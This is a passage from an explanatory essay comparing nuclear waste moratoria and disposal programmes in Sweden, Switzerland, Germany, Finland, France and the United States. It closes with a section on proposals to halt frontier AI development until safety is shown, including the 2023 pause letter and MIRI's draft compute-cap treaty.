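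The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) gave the government its own opinion on the same day and recommended a licence. According to *The pronouncements*, a page from the Swedish nuclear waste council (Kärnavfallsrådet), SSM considered SKB capable of producing the necessary updated safety reports. SKB would need SSM to approve one before construction, another before trial operation and a third before routine operation. SKB's *Swedish Radiation Safety Authority recommends approval of the Spent Fuel Repository* summarises SSM's view that the company "has the potential to meet" the law's requirements.

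The court and SSM disagreed mainly about when SKB had to prove its case. The court applied the Environmental Code and wanted the evidence before the government approved the project. SSM applied the nuclear law, under which a licence starts a series of reviews. SSM's approach is sensible for a project that takes about 70 years from the start of construction to closure, since SKB will learn things underground that it cannot learn from the surface. Its drawback is that refusing the next step becomes harder as more money goes into the project.

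The court had also asked who would be responsible for the repository centuries after closure. Parliament gave final responsibility to the state in 2020. The council of Östhammar, the municipality that includes Forsmark, voted to accept the repository, and the government granted a licence on 27 January 2022.

SKB has since updated its safety analysis and says that, with more data than before, it again concluded that a safe repository can be built at Forsmark. The environmental group Milkas (2025) wants the whole project ended. It says that harmful amounts of radioactive material could escape within 100 to 1,000 years, the period for which the court wanted the fullest proof.

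### Forsmark in 2026

The environmental permit came in October 2024, and SKB's *Construction begins on Swedish Spent Fuel Repository* describes the ground-breaking in January 2025. Opponents appealed, but the Supreme Court let the permit stand in October 2025, as the host municipality, Östhammars kommun, told its councillors.

SKB has so far worked only on the surface. By June 2026 it had felled trees, filled in an area of water and begun building a water treatment plant and a bridge for the canisters, according to Östhammars kommun's *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan* (2026). It cannot excavate rock until SSM approves the safety report that SKB submitted in January 2025. In February 2026 SSM circulated draft conditions on how SKB should study the rock and adapt the repository to it.

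SKB expects to need about ten years after that approval before it can bury any fuel. If SSM approved the report at the start of 2027, the first canister would go underground in about 2037, 58 years after the government declared the condition met. SKB would then keep extending the tunnels into the 2080s. Finland is well ahead, having licensed its repository to operate in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

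The research reviews also continue every three years. SKB submitted its eighteenth programme in October 2025, and the government approved the programme's continuation in June 2026 (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar*, 2026).

### Was the decision of 1979 premature?

Critics say that the Act gave the industry, which had finished reactors waiting, a reason to play down problems and leave objections for later. Folkkampanjen argues that officials quietly helped the industry get around the law, and that the government weakened "completely safe" to "safe enough" so that more reactors could start. *Model or Muddle?* adds that the ruling provoked people who had supported the principle of making no more waste until there was somewhere to put it.

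Later events also support the critics. Sweden abandoned the waste form and the canister that the government approved, and it is not building at Sternö. At Forsmark, investigators drilled 25 cored boreholes, some of them 1,000 metres deep, and produced about 800 scientific reports, according to a British government notice, *Swedish Government approves plans for underground repository for spent nuclear fuel* (2022). One would expect a claim to have shown "where" to rest on evidence of this kind. Even with this evidence, the court had doubts about the canister.

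The best defence of the decision is that nobody needed a finished repository in 1979. Under KBS-1 the glass would not return before 1990 and would then cool for about 30 years, so burial would begin around 2020 at the earliest. KBS pointed out that engineers could use that time to improve the method, and they did, while keeping the basic idea of sealed canisters packed in clay deep in hard rock. In the meantime Sweden has kept its spent fuel in a central underground pool at Oskarshamn, which opened in 1985. A defender could fairly add that replacing titanium with copper is what a research programme is supposed to do, and that SKB now has a site where it and the regulator think the method can work.

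This is a good argument for letting the reactors start, but it does not show that their owners had met the condition. It rests on confidence that disposal would be ready when Sweden needed it, which was the American regulator's test. The Swedish Parliament had asked the owners to show how and where they would dispose of the waste, and seven of the eight geologists had said that the owners had not shown where. The government's decision was lawful, since the Act left the judgement to the government, but premature by the Act's own standard. If ministers thought the standard unreasonable, they could have asked Parliament in 1979 to change it, which Parliament did five years later.

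## What happened when Switzerland and Germany set conditions in stages?

In 1978 and 1979 the Swiss authorities made the operation of nuclear plants depend on a project, due by the end of 1985, that guaranteed safe disposal of their waste. In 1988 the government found the proof incomplete but let every plant keep running. West Germany accepted evidence of progress instead, including exploration of a salt dome at Gorleben that a site search ruled out in 2020.

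### The Swiss decree

The Swiss parliament's decree *Bundesbeschluss zum Atomgesetz* (1978) introduced a general licence for new nuclear installations. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, would decide on each licence, and parliament had to approve it. A reactor could get one only if permanent, safe disposal of its waste was guaranteed. The decree also made waste producers pay for disposal.

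Plants that were running or under construction needed no general licence. Planned plants with an approved site but no construction permit needed only a review of whether the country would use the electricity. They could not start operating without a project that guaranteed disposal, but their owners could build first and supply the proof later.

Parliament meant the decree as an informal answer to a popular initiative against nuclear power. According to Année Politique Suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics, the more radical opponents forced a referendum on it. Voters approved it in May 1979 by an official count of 982,634 to 444,422 (Bundesrat 1979).

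Ministers, not the decree, imposed the waste condition on existing plants. HSK's *Gutachten zum Projekt Gewähr 1985* (1986), a review by the federal nuclear safety inspectorate, lists their orders. The energy department imposed the condition on Beznau, Mühleberg and Gösgen in 1978, and the Federal Council imposed it on Leibstadt in 1979. Each plant could operate only if a project guaranteeing disposal was available by 31 December 1985. There was a penalty for missing this date, at least on paper, whereas the American regulator's forecasts had none.

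### What counted as a guarantee

The operators gave the job to Nagra, a waste cooperative that they had founded with the federal government in 1972. For several years Nagra had no official definition of the guarantee, or *Gewähr*, that it had to provide. In 1982 a federal working group proposed one. The project had to remove fundamental doubts about whether disposal was feasible. It also had to use a model example to show solutions that would very probably work, but it did not have to be ready to build.

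The safety standard was more exact. A 1980 rule required that a sealed repository never expose anyone to more than 10 millirem a year from realistic events. The average person in Switzerland received about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

The Basel politician Weder (1988), in *Projekt «Gewähr». Nichteinhaltung der Termine*, accused the government of weakening the requirement. He said it had promised in 1979 to demand complete, site-specific projects for every kind of waste, and had later withdrawn the promise. The government replied that it had adapted some requirements as the work produced new knowledge, but had made no concessions and had not changed the safety limits. Both accounts may be accurate, since the permitted dose stayed the same but Nagra needed less evidence about a real site.

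The deadline also affected which sites Nagra could use. Another member of parliament, Steinegger (1983), warned in *Radioaktive Abfälle. Endlager* that time pressure would favour sites where data already existed. The government conceded that work on low- and intermediate-level waste would have to rely on existing studies because there was no time for new fieldwork. It refused to extend the deadline before seeing the report, and called the whole project an intermediate step.

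### Project Gewähr

For high-level waste, Nagra chose the crystalline rock, mostly granite and gneiss, beneath northern Switzerland. It drilled six deep boreholes between October 1982 and February 1985. The drill reached crystalline rock at 315 metres at Böttstein, about as expected, but only at 2,112 metres at Weiach. HSK's *Entsorgungsnachweis* (2005), a history of the Swiss programme, explains that Nagra had found a trough of ancient sediments about 10 kilometres wide and at least 40 kilometres long. Nagra dropped five other planned boreholes as a result.

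It delivered Project Gewähr in January 1985, in eight volumes supported by about 150 technical reports. The sixth borehole reached its final depth a month later, too late to contribute to the project.

HSK divided the high-level waste proof into two main questions. It asked whether a repository would be safe if all the surrounding rock had the properties measured at Böttstein, and whether enough rock like that could be found. Nagra needed a yes to both, because a repository designed for such rock can't be built without enough of it.

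On safety, HSK gave a cautious, conditional yes. Doses stayed below the limit under almost all its assumptions. Under very pessimistic ones, they stayed below it for about 10,000 years, then rose to a few hundred millirem a year after several hundred thousand years, roughly the level of natural background radiation. The result depended heavily on how water would travel through the rock. HSK also wanted more work on accidents and on colloids, tiny particles that might carry radioactive material through groundwater.

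The site question remained largely open. Nagra needed a block of rock several square kilometres across and several hundred metres deep, with only about ten cubic metres of water flowing through the repository each year. The boreholes had shown varied, broken rock, which made it hard to predict conditions between the holes. Drilling more holes would help, but each one might damage the barrier. HSK concluded that Nagra had not yet adequately shown that safe disposal of high-level waste was feasible in Switzerland.

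For low- and intermediate-level waste, Nagra used a model repository inside the Oberbauenstock, a mountain in central Switzerland. It chose the mountain because a motorway tunnel had already revealed some of the geology. HSK said this part was less well supported by exploration than the part on high-level waste, and reviewed it less intensively. The calculated doses were below the limit, but hardly anyone had studied how water moved inside the mountain.

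### The deadline passes

Nagra had submitted a project on time, but only the Federal Council could decide whether it provided the guarantee. The operating licences of Beznau II and Mühleberg were due to expire on the same day as the waste deadline. *Hängige Bewilligungsverfahren* (2006), a licensing record from the federal energy office (BFE), shows that both plants received extensions on 13 November 1985, seven weeks before the deadline and ten months before HSK finished its review. Beznau II's licence was extended to the end of 1993 and Mühleberg's to the end of 1992.

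On 3 June 1988, the Federal Council accepted the proof for low- and intermediate-level waste. For high-level waste, it accepted the safety proof and had no objections on construction, but found that Nagra had not shown that a large enough body of suitable rock existed. It told the operators to extend their research to sedimentary rocks. It let the existing plants keep their licences until it ruled on the missing part of the proof, and it set no new date.

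This verdict was more honest than a simple yes. But the Bundesrat's 2006 restatement of the safety finding included none of HSK's qualifications. The government also fully accepted the part of the project with the weaker site data. Nagra later planned the actual repository for that waste at a different site, Wellenberg, and voters in the canton of Nidwalden blocked it in 1995.

Political opposition stopped new plants before the waste condition had much chance to. Kaiseraugst, near Basel, received its general licence from the Federal Council in 1981 and parliament's approval in 1985. In 1989 parliament approved a 350 million franc settlement for not building it. Members of a parliamentary committee had stressed that Kaiseraugst was a special case and that companies defeated by public resistance should normally bear their own losses (Bundesversammlung (1988)). The owners of another project,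 Graben, sued anyway after failing to get a general licence, and settled for 227 million francs in 1996.

### The proof in clay

Nagra had begun looking at sedimentary rocks in 1986, when the government's verdict was already foreseeable. It compared seven and by 1994 had chosen Opalinus Clay, a claystone that lets very little water through and can seal its own cracks by swelling. Its layers are also easier to predict from a few boreholes than the structure of fractured crystalline rock. Nagra surveyed the Zürcher Weinland, a district north of Zurich, and drilled there in 1998–99. It submitted the new proof in December 2002.

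Three months later, parliament passed a new nuclear law. It gave owners of existing plants ten years from 2005, when the law took effect, to supply any missing proof, and the Federal Council could extend this by five years. This deadline put much less pressure on Nagra than the 1985 deadline had, because the proof was already under review.

Several Swiss expert bodies and an international panel reviewed the work. They considered, for example, whether erosion might uncover the waste. The district is rising by about 0.1 millimetres a year, or 100 metres in a million years, and the repository would be about 600 metres down. Nagra calculated that even if a glacier carved a valley across the district, 250 to 300 metres of rock would remain above the waste.

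The Swiss Social Democrats and Greens argued that such a proof was impossible in principle, and other objectors said it would be possible only in hindsight, after tens of thousands of years. The Federal Council answered that the law required proof of basic feasibility. Nagra had to show that a large enough body of suitable rock very probably existed, so that further exploration and later construction had a reasonable prospect of success. The Council accepted the proof on 28 June 2006, more than twenty years after the original deadline.

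However, it refused Nagra's request to concentrate further research on the Zürcher Weinland and required a comparison with other regions. It also told the operators to list every question the reviewers had left open, such as the choice of canister material and the effects of gas from corroding metal, and to explain when and how they would answer each one.

Nagra (2022) describes a site search that also ran in stages, with further safety studies in several regions and then deeper investigation of those that remained. In 2015 Nagra proposed setting aside the Nördlich Lägern region, but the regulator found its reasons insufficient and the region stayed in the search. In 2022, after more drilling, Nagra chose it for the repository. The company applied for a general licence in November 2024. If the Federal Council and parliament approve, opponents can still call a national referendum.

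Nördlich Lägern has the same host rock as the different site Nagra used to make its case in 2002. The 2006 finding has therefore held up better than Sweden's 1979 approval of the Sternö rock.

### Brokdorf and the German principles

West Germany amended its Atomic Energy Act in 1976 to make operators either reuse their spent fuel safely or dispose of it properly as waste. The federal government had to provide repositories, but the law set no date for opening one.

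Courts soon began to enforce the duty. In February 1977 an administrative court in Schleswig stopped work on the Brokdorf reactor, on the lower Elbe, partly because nobody had made adequate provision for its waste. An appeals court in Lüneburg kept the halt in place that October.

The federal and state governments responded by agreeing on common principles for what counted as adequate provision, and they revised these principles in 1980. An operator had to show where its spent fuel would go for the next six years, for instance with a reprocessing contract or storage space. Licensing also depended on general progress, such as preparing interim stores and exploring Gorleben. An operator could keep renewing its six-year plan for decades even if no repository was built. Work at Brokdorf resumed in 1981, and the reactor started up in 1986.

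These principles were agreements between governments, and some politicians wanted firmer rules. A bill printed by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, would have made proof of disposal a statutory requirement for existing plants. It would also have banned reprocessing and given interim stores a secure legal basis.

Gorleben, in Lower Saxony, became the candidate site in 1977. According to the German nuclear industry association DAtF (2015), the federal and state governments selected it on the condition that exploration found nothing against it. Critics therefore had to show that the salt was unsuitable, and the site could count as progress as long as exploration continued. Gorleben also became a focus of protest against nuclear power in general.

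In 2013 the Bundestag passed a law to restart the search across the whole country, a decision DAtF attributes to politics. In 2020 the federal waste company left Gorleben off its list of areas worth further study for geological reasons, including weaknesses in the rock above the salt. The Brokdorf reactor closed at the end of 2021, having run for almost its whole life while Germany treated Gorleben as a possible destination for the waste.

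### Did the stages keep the work moving?

| | Switzerland | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that counted | Studies of safety, site and construction | Plans for spent fuel, interim storage, exploration |
| Who judged it | Federal Council, advised by regulators | State licensing authorities, subject to the courts |
| Deadline | 1985, then none, then 2015 | None for a repository |
| When proof fell short | Plants kept their licences | Courts stopped work at Brokdorf for a time |
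| Position in 2026 | Site chosen, licence application filed | Search restarted, Gorleben excluded |

The Swiss record gives some support to setting conditions in stages. In 1978 the crystalline rock of northern Switzerland was, in HSK's words, still largely "terra incognita", and Nagra assumed in its plans that the rock was unbroken. By 1985 Nagra had drilled through it and knew otherwise. Swiss ministers could accept one part of the proof and reject another, so they could admit the error without closing the plants, whereas Sweden's ministers could only grant or refuse permission to load fuel. Researchers also learned from the Swiss reviews and verdict what was missing, which pushed them towards a better rock.

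The deadline also caused problems. HSK said that Nagra had run studies in parallel that would have made more sense one after another, and sometimes had too little time to analyse the results. It recommended that future work continue without tight deadlines, with a progress report about every four years. This was reasonable scientific advice, but it removed the pressure of a deadline. After 1988 Nagra gave priority to the repository for less radioactive waste, and fieldwork on high-level waste continued at a lower intensity until the Nidwalden vote in 1995.

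Germany's version was more open to abuse because it gave operators credit for exploring a site before anyone knew whether it was suitable. An operator benefited from Gorleben as long as work there continued, whereas a clear negative result would have threatened its licences. Judges showed at Brokdorf that they could enforce the disposal duty when ministers would not. But once governments had agreed that interim steps were enough, an operator could meet the official test without proof that Gorleben was suitable.

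Some Swiss licences ran for fixed terms, so the government could have kept pressure on plant owners without threatening an immediate shutdown. In 1988, ministers could have told the owners of Mühleberg and Beznau II that their licences would be renewed only if Nagra had found suitable rock. Instead, Mühleberg received another ten years in 1992 and Beznau II received ten in 1994. In December 2004, eighteen months before the government accepted the site proof, Beznau II received a licence with no expiry date.

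## Did the nuclear moratoria speed up or stall research on waste?

The Swedish and Swiss conditions probably sped up research on disposal for several years, because the companies that wanted to run reactors could do the research themselves. California's condition had no visible effect, since only the federal government could satisfy it. Finland, which had no waste moratorium, has got further with disposal than any of the three, but it uses a method that Swedish companies developed under Sweden's condition.

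### How a moratorium changes the incentives

Suppose a company would gain an amount *V* if the halt ended, and that research costing *C* would raise the chance of meeting the release condition by *Δp*. The research is worth paying for if

*Δp* × *V* > *C*.

A moratorium can make *V* very large. For the owner of a finished reactor that cannot load fuel, *V* is most of the plant's value. But if another body controls disposal, *Δp* is close to zero, so the size of *V* hardly matters and the company would do better to campaign for repeal or build somewhere else. *V* shrinks if demand for reactors falls, and it drops to zero once the company has its permit.

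Opponents of nuclear power have a reason to resist a repository, and perhaps even the test drilling for one, because a repository would allow new reactors. *Waiting for the Nuclear Renaissance* records demands that existing plants close before anyone makes a final decision about the waste they have already produced. A moratorium could also slow research by shrinking the industry that pays for it.

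### Sweden and Switzerland under pressure

Swedish research began before the moratorium, with a government commission on radioactive waste set up in 1972. The utilities launched their KBS project after the election of an anti-nuclear prime minister but before the Stipulation Act passed, and had a repository design within a year. *Model or Muddle?* says the Act forced the industry to act quickly. That explanation fits the dates if the utilities were responding to a law they expected.

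The Act may also have influenced what the utilities studied. Its second route to a permit, direct disposal of spent fuel, gave them a reason to design the copper canister even though they had signed reprocessing contracts with French and British companies. American pressure against reprocessing also favored direct disposal, so the Act was only partly responsible.

Sweden's nuclear industry continued its waste research because of a legal duty, not because of the moratorium, and a fee on nuclear electricity paid for the work. According to Persson, Swedish law prohibited licences for new reactors from 1987 until 2011, and a breakthrough on waste would not have lifted that ban. During the ban, the industry opened the Äspö Hard Rock Laboratory in 1995, tested full-size copper canisters there, and began investigating two possible repository sites in 2000.

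The ban on new reactors may even have made disposal easier to discuss. *Model or Muddle?* describes Swedish waste policy as calm between 1980 and 2006, when the country expected to phase out nuclear power and so have a limited amount of waste. Local consent also helped. Beyond Nuclear's *Consent Based Siting and Success Stories* (2025) reports that SKB identified five potential sites and approached the three communities that already had nuclear facilities. Two of the councils agreed to further investigation.

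In Switzerland, the waste cooperative Nagra already existed when the government imposed its condition, but it drilled its six deep boreholes only in the roughly three years before the 1985 deadline. Fieldwork on high-level waste slowed once the government let the plants keep running without setting a new deadline. The deadline therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the threat to the plants, though Nagra also needed time to change its plans after finding less suitable rock than it expected.

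### Finland's timetable

Finland amended its nuclear law in 1978 to cover waste, and in 1983 the government set a timetable. Palonen, an employee of the waste company Posiva, writes in *Spent Nuclear Fuel Management and Disposal in Finland* (2016) that the timetable included milestones for choosing a site, designing the repository and assessing its safety. PNNL, an American national laboratory, gives the later dates.

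| Step | Target set in 1983 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a site | By the end of 2000 | Government approved Olkiluoto in December 2000, parliament in May 2001 |
| Start construction | 2010 | Underground research facility from 2004, construction licence in 2015 |
| Accept the first waste | 2020 | Operating licence in October 2026, no start date yet |

The first target slipped by about five months and the last by at least six years, which is a very good record for this industry. Finland did not delay new reactors until the repository was ready, and its parliament approved a fifth reactor in 2002.

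The power companies had other reasons to do the work. They were legally responsible for their own waste and had to pay into a state fund in advance. In 1994 Finland also banned the import and export of nuclear waste, which ended shipments of spent fuel from the Loviisa plant to Russia. The following year, the two companies that owned the country's reactors set up Posiva.

Researchers screened the whole country, then compared four sites in detail. Posiva's safety assessment found all four suitable but gave no objective way to rank them, so the company chose largely on social acceptance and infrastructure. Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, already had reactors and would produce most of the spent fuel. Eurajoki could have vetoed the project, but its council accepted it by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000. Appeals delayed the government's decision until December.

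Parliament ratified the decision by 159 votes to 3. Palonen says that an overwhelming majority of those who voted for the repository were on record as opponents of nuclear power, mainly of new reactors. That claim is hard to reconcile with the same parliament's approval of a new reactor a year later. But so large a majority must have included many opponents of new reactors, who could support the repository without agreeing to any particular plant.

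In 2004, Posiva began digging Onkalo, an underground research facility at the planned site, and designed its tunnels to serve later as an entrance to the repository. In 2009, it gave the regulator, STUK, a preliminary version of its construction application so that STUK could point out missing evidence before the actual application in 2012. Early review is sensible for a difficult safety case because the applicant learns about weaknesses while it still has time to do more research.

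The last stage took longer than planned. STUK began reviewing the operating application in May 2022, and the ministry wanted its opinion by the end of 2023, but STUK didn't publish its assessment until August 2026. Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) announced that the government had granted the licence on 22 October. World Nuclear News reports that Posiva must still finish its tests and pass another STUK inspection before it can start. Posiva must also submit a new safety assessment within ten years. The licence covers fuel for about 3,300 canisters, and burial is likely to continue into the 2120s.

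However, Finland is hard to compare with Sweden because the Finnish plan used the Swedish concept, according to Finnish Energy's *Safely in the ancient bedrock* (2023). *Waiting for the Nuclear Renaissance* argues that this technology made many more sites feasible because it reduced the demands on the rock. If the Stipulation Act helped to produce the Swedish method, Finland benefited from the Act too. Finland's success shows that a country can build a repository without a moratorium of its own, but not how quickly Finland would have progressed if Sweden had done less.

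### France's research law

France also had no waste moratorium, but it set a deadline for research. A 1991 law, usually called the Bataille law, gave researchers fifteen years to study three options: separating the longest-lived elements and converting them into shorter-lived ones, burying the waste deep underground, or storing it for long periods near the surface. Parliament would then return to the subject. Reactor permits did not depend on the result.

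nuclear-news' *Cigéo* (2026) gives the later history. Bure, in eastern France, became the chosen site in 1998, and Andra, the national radioactive waste agency, established an underground laboratory there the next year. In 2006, when the fifteen years were up, Parliament opted for deep disposal that people could reverse for 100 years. Another law in 2016 set out how Andra could create the repository, called Cigéo.

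The law therefore produced a decision on time, but the repository has taken much longer. A public debate in 2013 was disrupted. In September 2026 an inquiry commission gave Cigéo a favourable opinion, which Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) describes as a necessary step before the government can authorise it. The commission wanted Parliament to have more control over the pilot phase and over reviews of whether to reverse the project, according to Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l'autorisation de création* (2026). If the government authorises the project, the first waste would arrive in about 2050, almost 60 years after the research law.

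### The American programme

Congress tried to deal with responsibility, money and deadlines together in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), a notice of a congressional hearing, summarises the Act. The Energy Department had to find two repository sites through a scientific process, consult the affected states and tribes, and start taking spent fuel from the utilities by 31 January 1998. The utilities' customers would pay a fee of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, or about $7.9 million a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time.

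In 1987 Congress dropped the other candidate sites and told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. This saved the cost of investigating several sites but left the programme with no alternative if Yucca Mountain failed. Nevada objected strongly, but in 2002 the energy secretary declared the site suitable and Congress designated it. In Finland, by contrast, the municipality could have refused to host the repository. The department applied for a licence in 2008.

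Two years later the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application and dismantled the office responsible for it. According to the hearing notice, it did so for policy reasons, not technical ones. Funding for the site ended in 2011. In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume its review, and in 2015 the NRC found that the design met its safety requirements for the million years after closure. It made no final licensing decision, and about 300 objections were still unresolved. Congress has not funded the rest of the proceedings.

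The blog post *Yucca Mountain Is Dead. Except It Isn't* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) puts spending on the site at nearly $15 billion. The programme produced enough research for the regulator to accept much of the safety case, but successive governments could not, or would not, overcome opposition to the repository, so it has not been built.

Missing the 1998 deadline did carry a penalty, but it fell on taxpayers rather than the officials responsible for the delay. Utilities sued for the cost of storing fuel that the Energy Department had failed to collect, and the government has paid them $12.2 billion. The money comes from a permanent Treasury account that needs no vote in Congress, so legislators can let the delay continue without finding the damages in a budget. The department estimates that future liabilities could reach another $44 billion.

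In November 2013 the appeals court also ruled that the government could not keep collecting the fee without a plan for the waste. The department stopped charging it in May 2014, when it was bringing in about $750 million a year. Utilities could now recover much of their storage cost and no longer had to pay for disposal. They still wanted the fuel removed, but they were under less financial pressure than in 1982.

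By September 2026 the United States had over 99,000 tons of commercial spent fuel at 75 sites, and the total was growing by about 2,000 tons a year. Yucca Mountain remains the only repository site designated by law. Portuondo (2026), in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, reports that Nevada's two Democratic senators planned a bill to rule out the site permanently, in line with the White House's approach. The Energy Department has invited states to host "innovation campuses" instead of reviving Yucca Mountain. These campuses would combine waste disposal with fuel manufacturing, uranium enrichment and reprocessing. Six states have signed memoranda with the department, but none has yet agreed to host a campus.

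### Did the state moratoria affect federal research?

California's utilities had a strong reason to want the waste condition met, but federal agencies controlled both the research and the approval. The state moratoria might still have put pressure on Congress. Senator McClure tried and failed to include a clause in the 1982 Act declaring such conditions satisfied, which suggests that at least some legislators had noticed the moratoria. But his clause would have ended them without any further research.

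The federal government also had other reasons to study waste. Reactor owners were running out of storage space in states with and without moratoria, and the government had its own waste from nuclear weapons and naval reactors, now about 14,000 tons. It is hard to identify anything the federal programme did only because of California's law.

The moratoria also don't seem to have deprived research of much money. The two reactors planned at Sundesert in California would have paid about $15 million a year in fees at 90 per cent output, or 2 per cent of what the government was collecting from the whole industry. The Nuclear Waste Fund held $51 billion in September 2025, so a lack of fees from cancelled reactors did not keep a repository from opening.

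### The countries compared

The table includes spending where a figure is available, but the figures measure different things. The French figure is a forecast for the entire project, the Finnish figure is money set aside, and only the American figure is money spent on investigating and planning a site. None covers research alone, so they cannot show whether a moratorium increased it.

| Place | Halt tied to waste? | Who wanted permission | Who ran disposal work | Money | Position in late 2026 |
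|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes, 1977–84 | Reactor owners | Reactor owners | No comparable figure | Surface works under way, tunnelling awaits approval |
| Switzerland | Yes, from 1978 | Plant operators | Operators and federal government, through Nagra | No comparable figure | Site chosen, licence application filed |
| Germany | Court halts, then licensing conditions, from 1977 | Reactor owners | Federal government | No comparable figure | Site search restarted |
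| California | Yes, from 1976 | Utilities | US federal government | No state disposal programme | No approved disposal method |
| Finland | No | – | Reactor owners | €2.6 billion set aside by 2019 | Licensed, not yet operating |
| France | No | – | National agency | €33.36 billion forecast | Awaiting authorisation |
| United States, federal programme | Only a licensing halt, 2012–14 | Reactor owners | Energy Department | Nearly $15 billion spent on Yucca Mountain | No active repository project |

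Across these places, having an organisation with a lasting duty to do the work and a community willing to host the repository predicts progress better than having a moratorium does. Finland and France both have a site and had no moratorium. Among the places that did have one, Sweden and Switzerland, where companies could work towards getting it lifted, have sites, while Germany and California, where companies depended on a government to provide the repository, do not. This difference fits the idea that a moratorium works best when it falls on people who can solve the problem.

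The evidence that moratoria stalled research is weaker. Opponents in several countries fought repository sites, whether or not the law tied new reactors to a solution for waste. Nevada's politicians have resisted Yucca Mountain mainly because they do not want the waste in their state, and they would have that reason even if no new reactor depended on the site. Germany comes closest to showing that a moratorium stalled research, because its licensing rules rewarded continued exploration of Gorleben more than a clear answer about whether the salt there was suitable. But that problem came from how the milestones were defined, and a different milestone might have avoided it.

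### Why the causes are hard to separate

No known study measures how a moratorium changed research on nuclear waste. The closest international reviews are about finding sites. *Nuclear Waste Facility Siting* (Voss, Newman and Nagtzaam, 2016) looked for common factors in the success and failure of 39 siting attempts in democratic countries over 40 years, for waste ranging from low-level waste to spent fuel. *The Root Causes of Siting Failures in Nuclear Waste Management* (Greeves, Voss and Stoll, 2015) named only France, Sweden and Finland as examples of success, which it attributed partly to local and national consent. Eleven years later, none of the three has started burying spent fuel.

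A repository's status is a poor measure of research. American scientists did enough work on Yucca Mountain to satisfy the NRC on long-term safety, yet the project stopped. A better test would compare how annual research budgets, staff numbers and technical results changed after each moratorium with how they changed in similar countries that had none. That comparison would still be imperfect, because countries adopted moratoria when people were already worried about waste, and worried voters might have obtained more research without a moratorium. Sweden's 1972 commission is an example.

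American utilities placed almost no new orders for reactors in the three decades after 1978, even in states that would have allowed them. Costs had risen and electricity demand was growing more slowly than the utilities had expected. *V* in the inequality above was therefore falling just as the moratoria took effect, so a weak response from American companies is little evidence of how a growing industry would respond to a moratorium. In Sweden, by contrast, permission to start reactors was unusually valuable because several were finished or nearly finished.

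There are also very few countries to compare, and they differ in geology, politics, whether they reprocessed fuel, and who had to pay. Finland and Sweden shared a design, so they are not two independent cases. Physics Today's *European Union nations grapple with nuclear waste storage* reports that twelve other EU countries with nuclear waste plan to open deep repositories between the 2040s and the 2100s. Slow progress is normal, so it would be wrong to assume that a moratorium caused it wherever one exists.

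These cases support only a limited conclusion, that a moratorium can bring research forward when it blocks something valuable and the people it blocks are able to do the research. Sweden between 1976 and 1983 is the best example, because the utilities moved quickly and designed their project around the law's two routes to a permit. A strong research programme does not require a moratorium, since Finland managed with a timetable and a legal duty on the companies that produced the waste. A moratorium also does not keep research going after the permits are granted, and Sweden needed the 1984 Act to do that.

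## Which AI proposals would halt development until safety is shown?

Few current proposals to restrain AI would, like the nuclear moratoria, stop development until a technical problem is solved. The two that come closest are a public statement from October 2025 and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. A bill in the US Congress would also impose a halt, but the halt would end once a new agency had written safety rules. Most other plans would slow companies down or let outsiders inspect them.

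All of these proposals concern frontier AI. Companies train frontier models by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Because they do not program its behaviour line by line, they may not know exactly what it has learned to pursue. Alignment is the problem of making a model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary, and which models a ban covers can depend on the definition it uses.

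### From a six-month pause to an open-ended ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter about AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter called on laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" and on governments to "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories refused, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the laboratories kept training.

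The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no condition for ending it. It proposed using the time to write shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Flowers report had used almost the same words about nuclear waste in 1976. But the signatories did not say who would judge the protocols, or whether the pause should continue if the protocols fell short.

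The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date. The prohibition would remain until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so the prohibition would still allow much frontier development.

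Both conditions have to hold. Even if scientists agreed that the problem was solved, the public could still refuse, much as voters in Maine or Oregon could refuse a reactor after a repository had opened. As under the nuclear laws, the prohibition would stay in place if nobody acted. However, the statement is a short public appeal and does not specify how broad the consensus must be, how anyone would measure public support, or which body would announce that both conditions had been met.

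### A treaty with limits on computing

MIRI has argued for years that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a detailed draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

Members of the treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require developers to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and accept monitoring. By outside estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly 20 times the cap. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe.

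To enforce the cap, governments would track AI chips. They would have to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format, so 16 of them running at full speed would reach the cap in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years. Anyone who wanted to break the rule quickly would need a larger cluster, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding.

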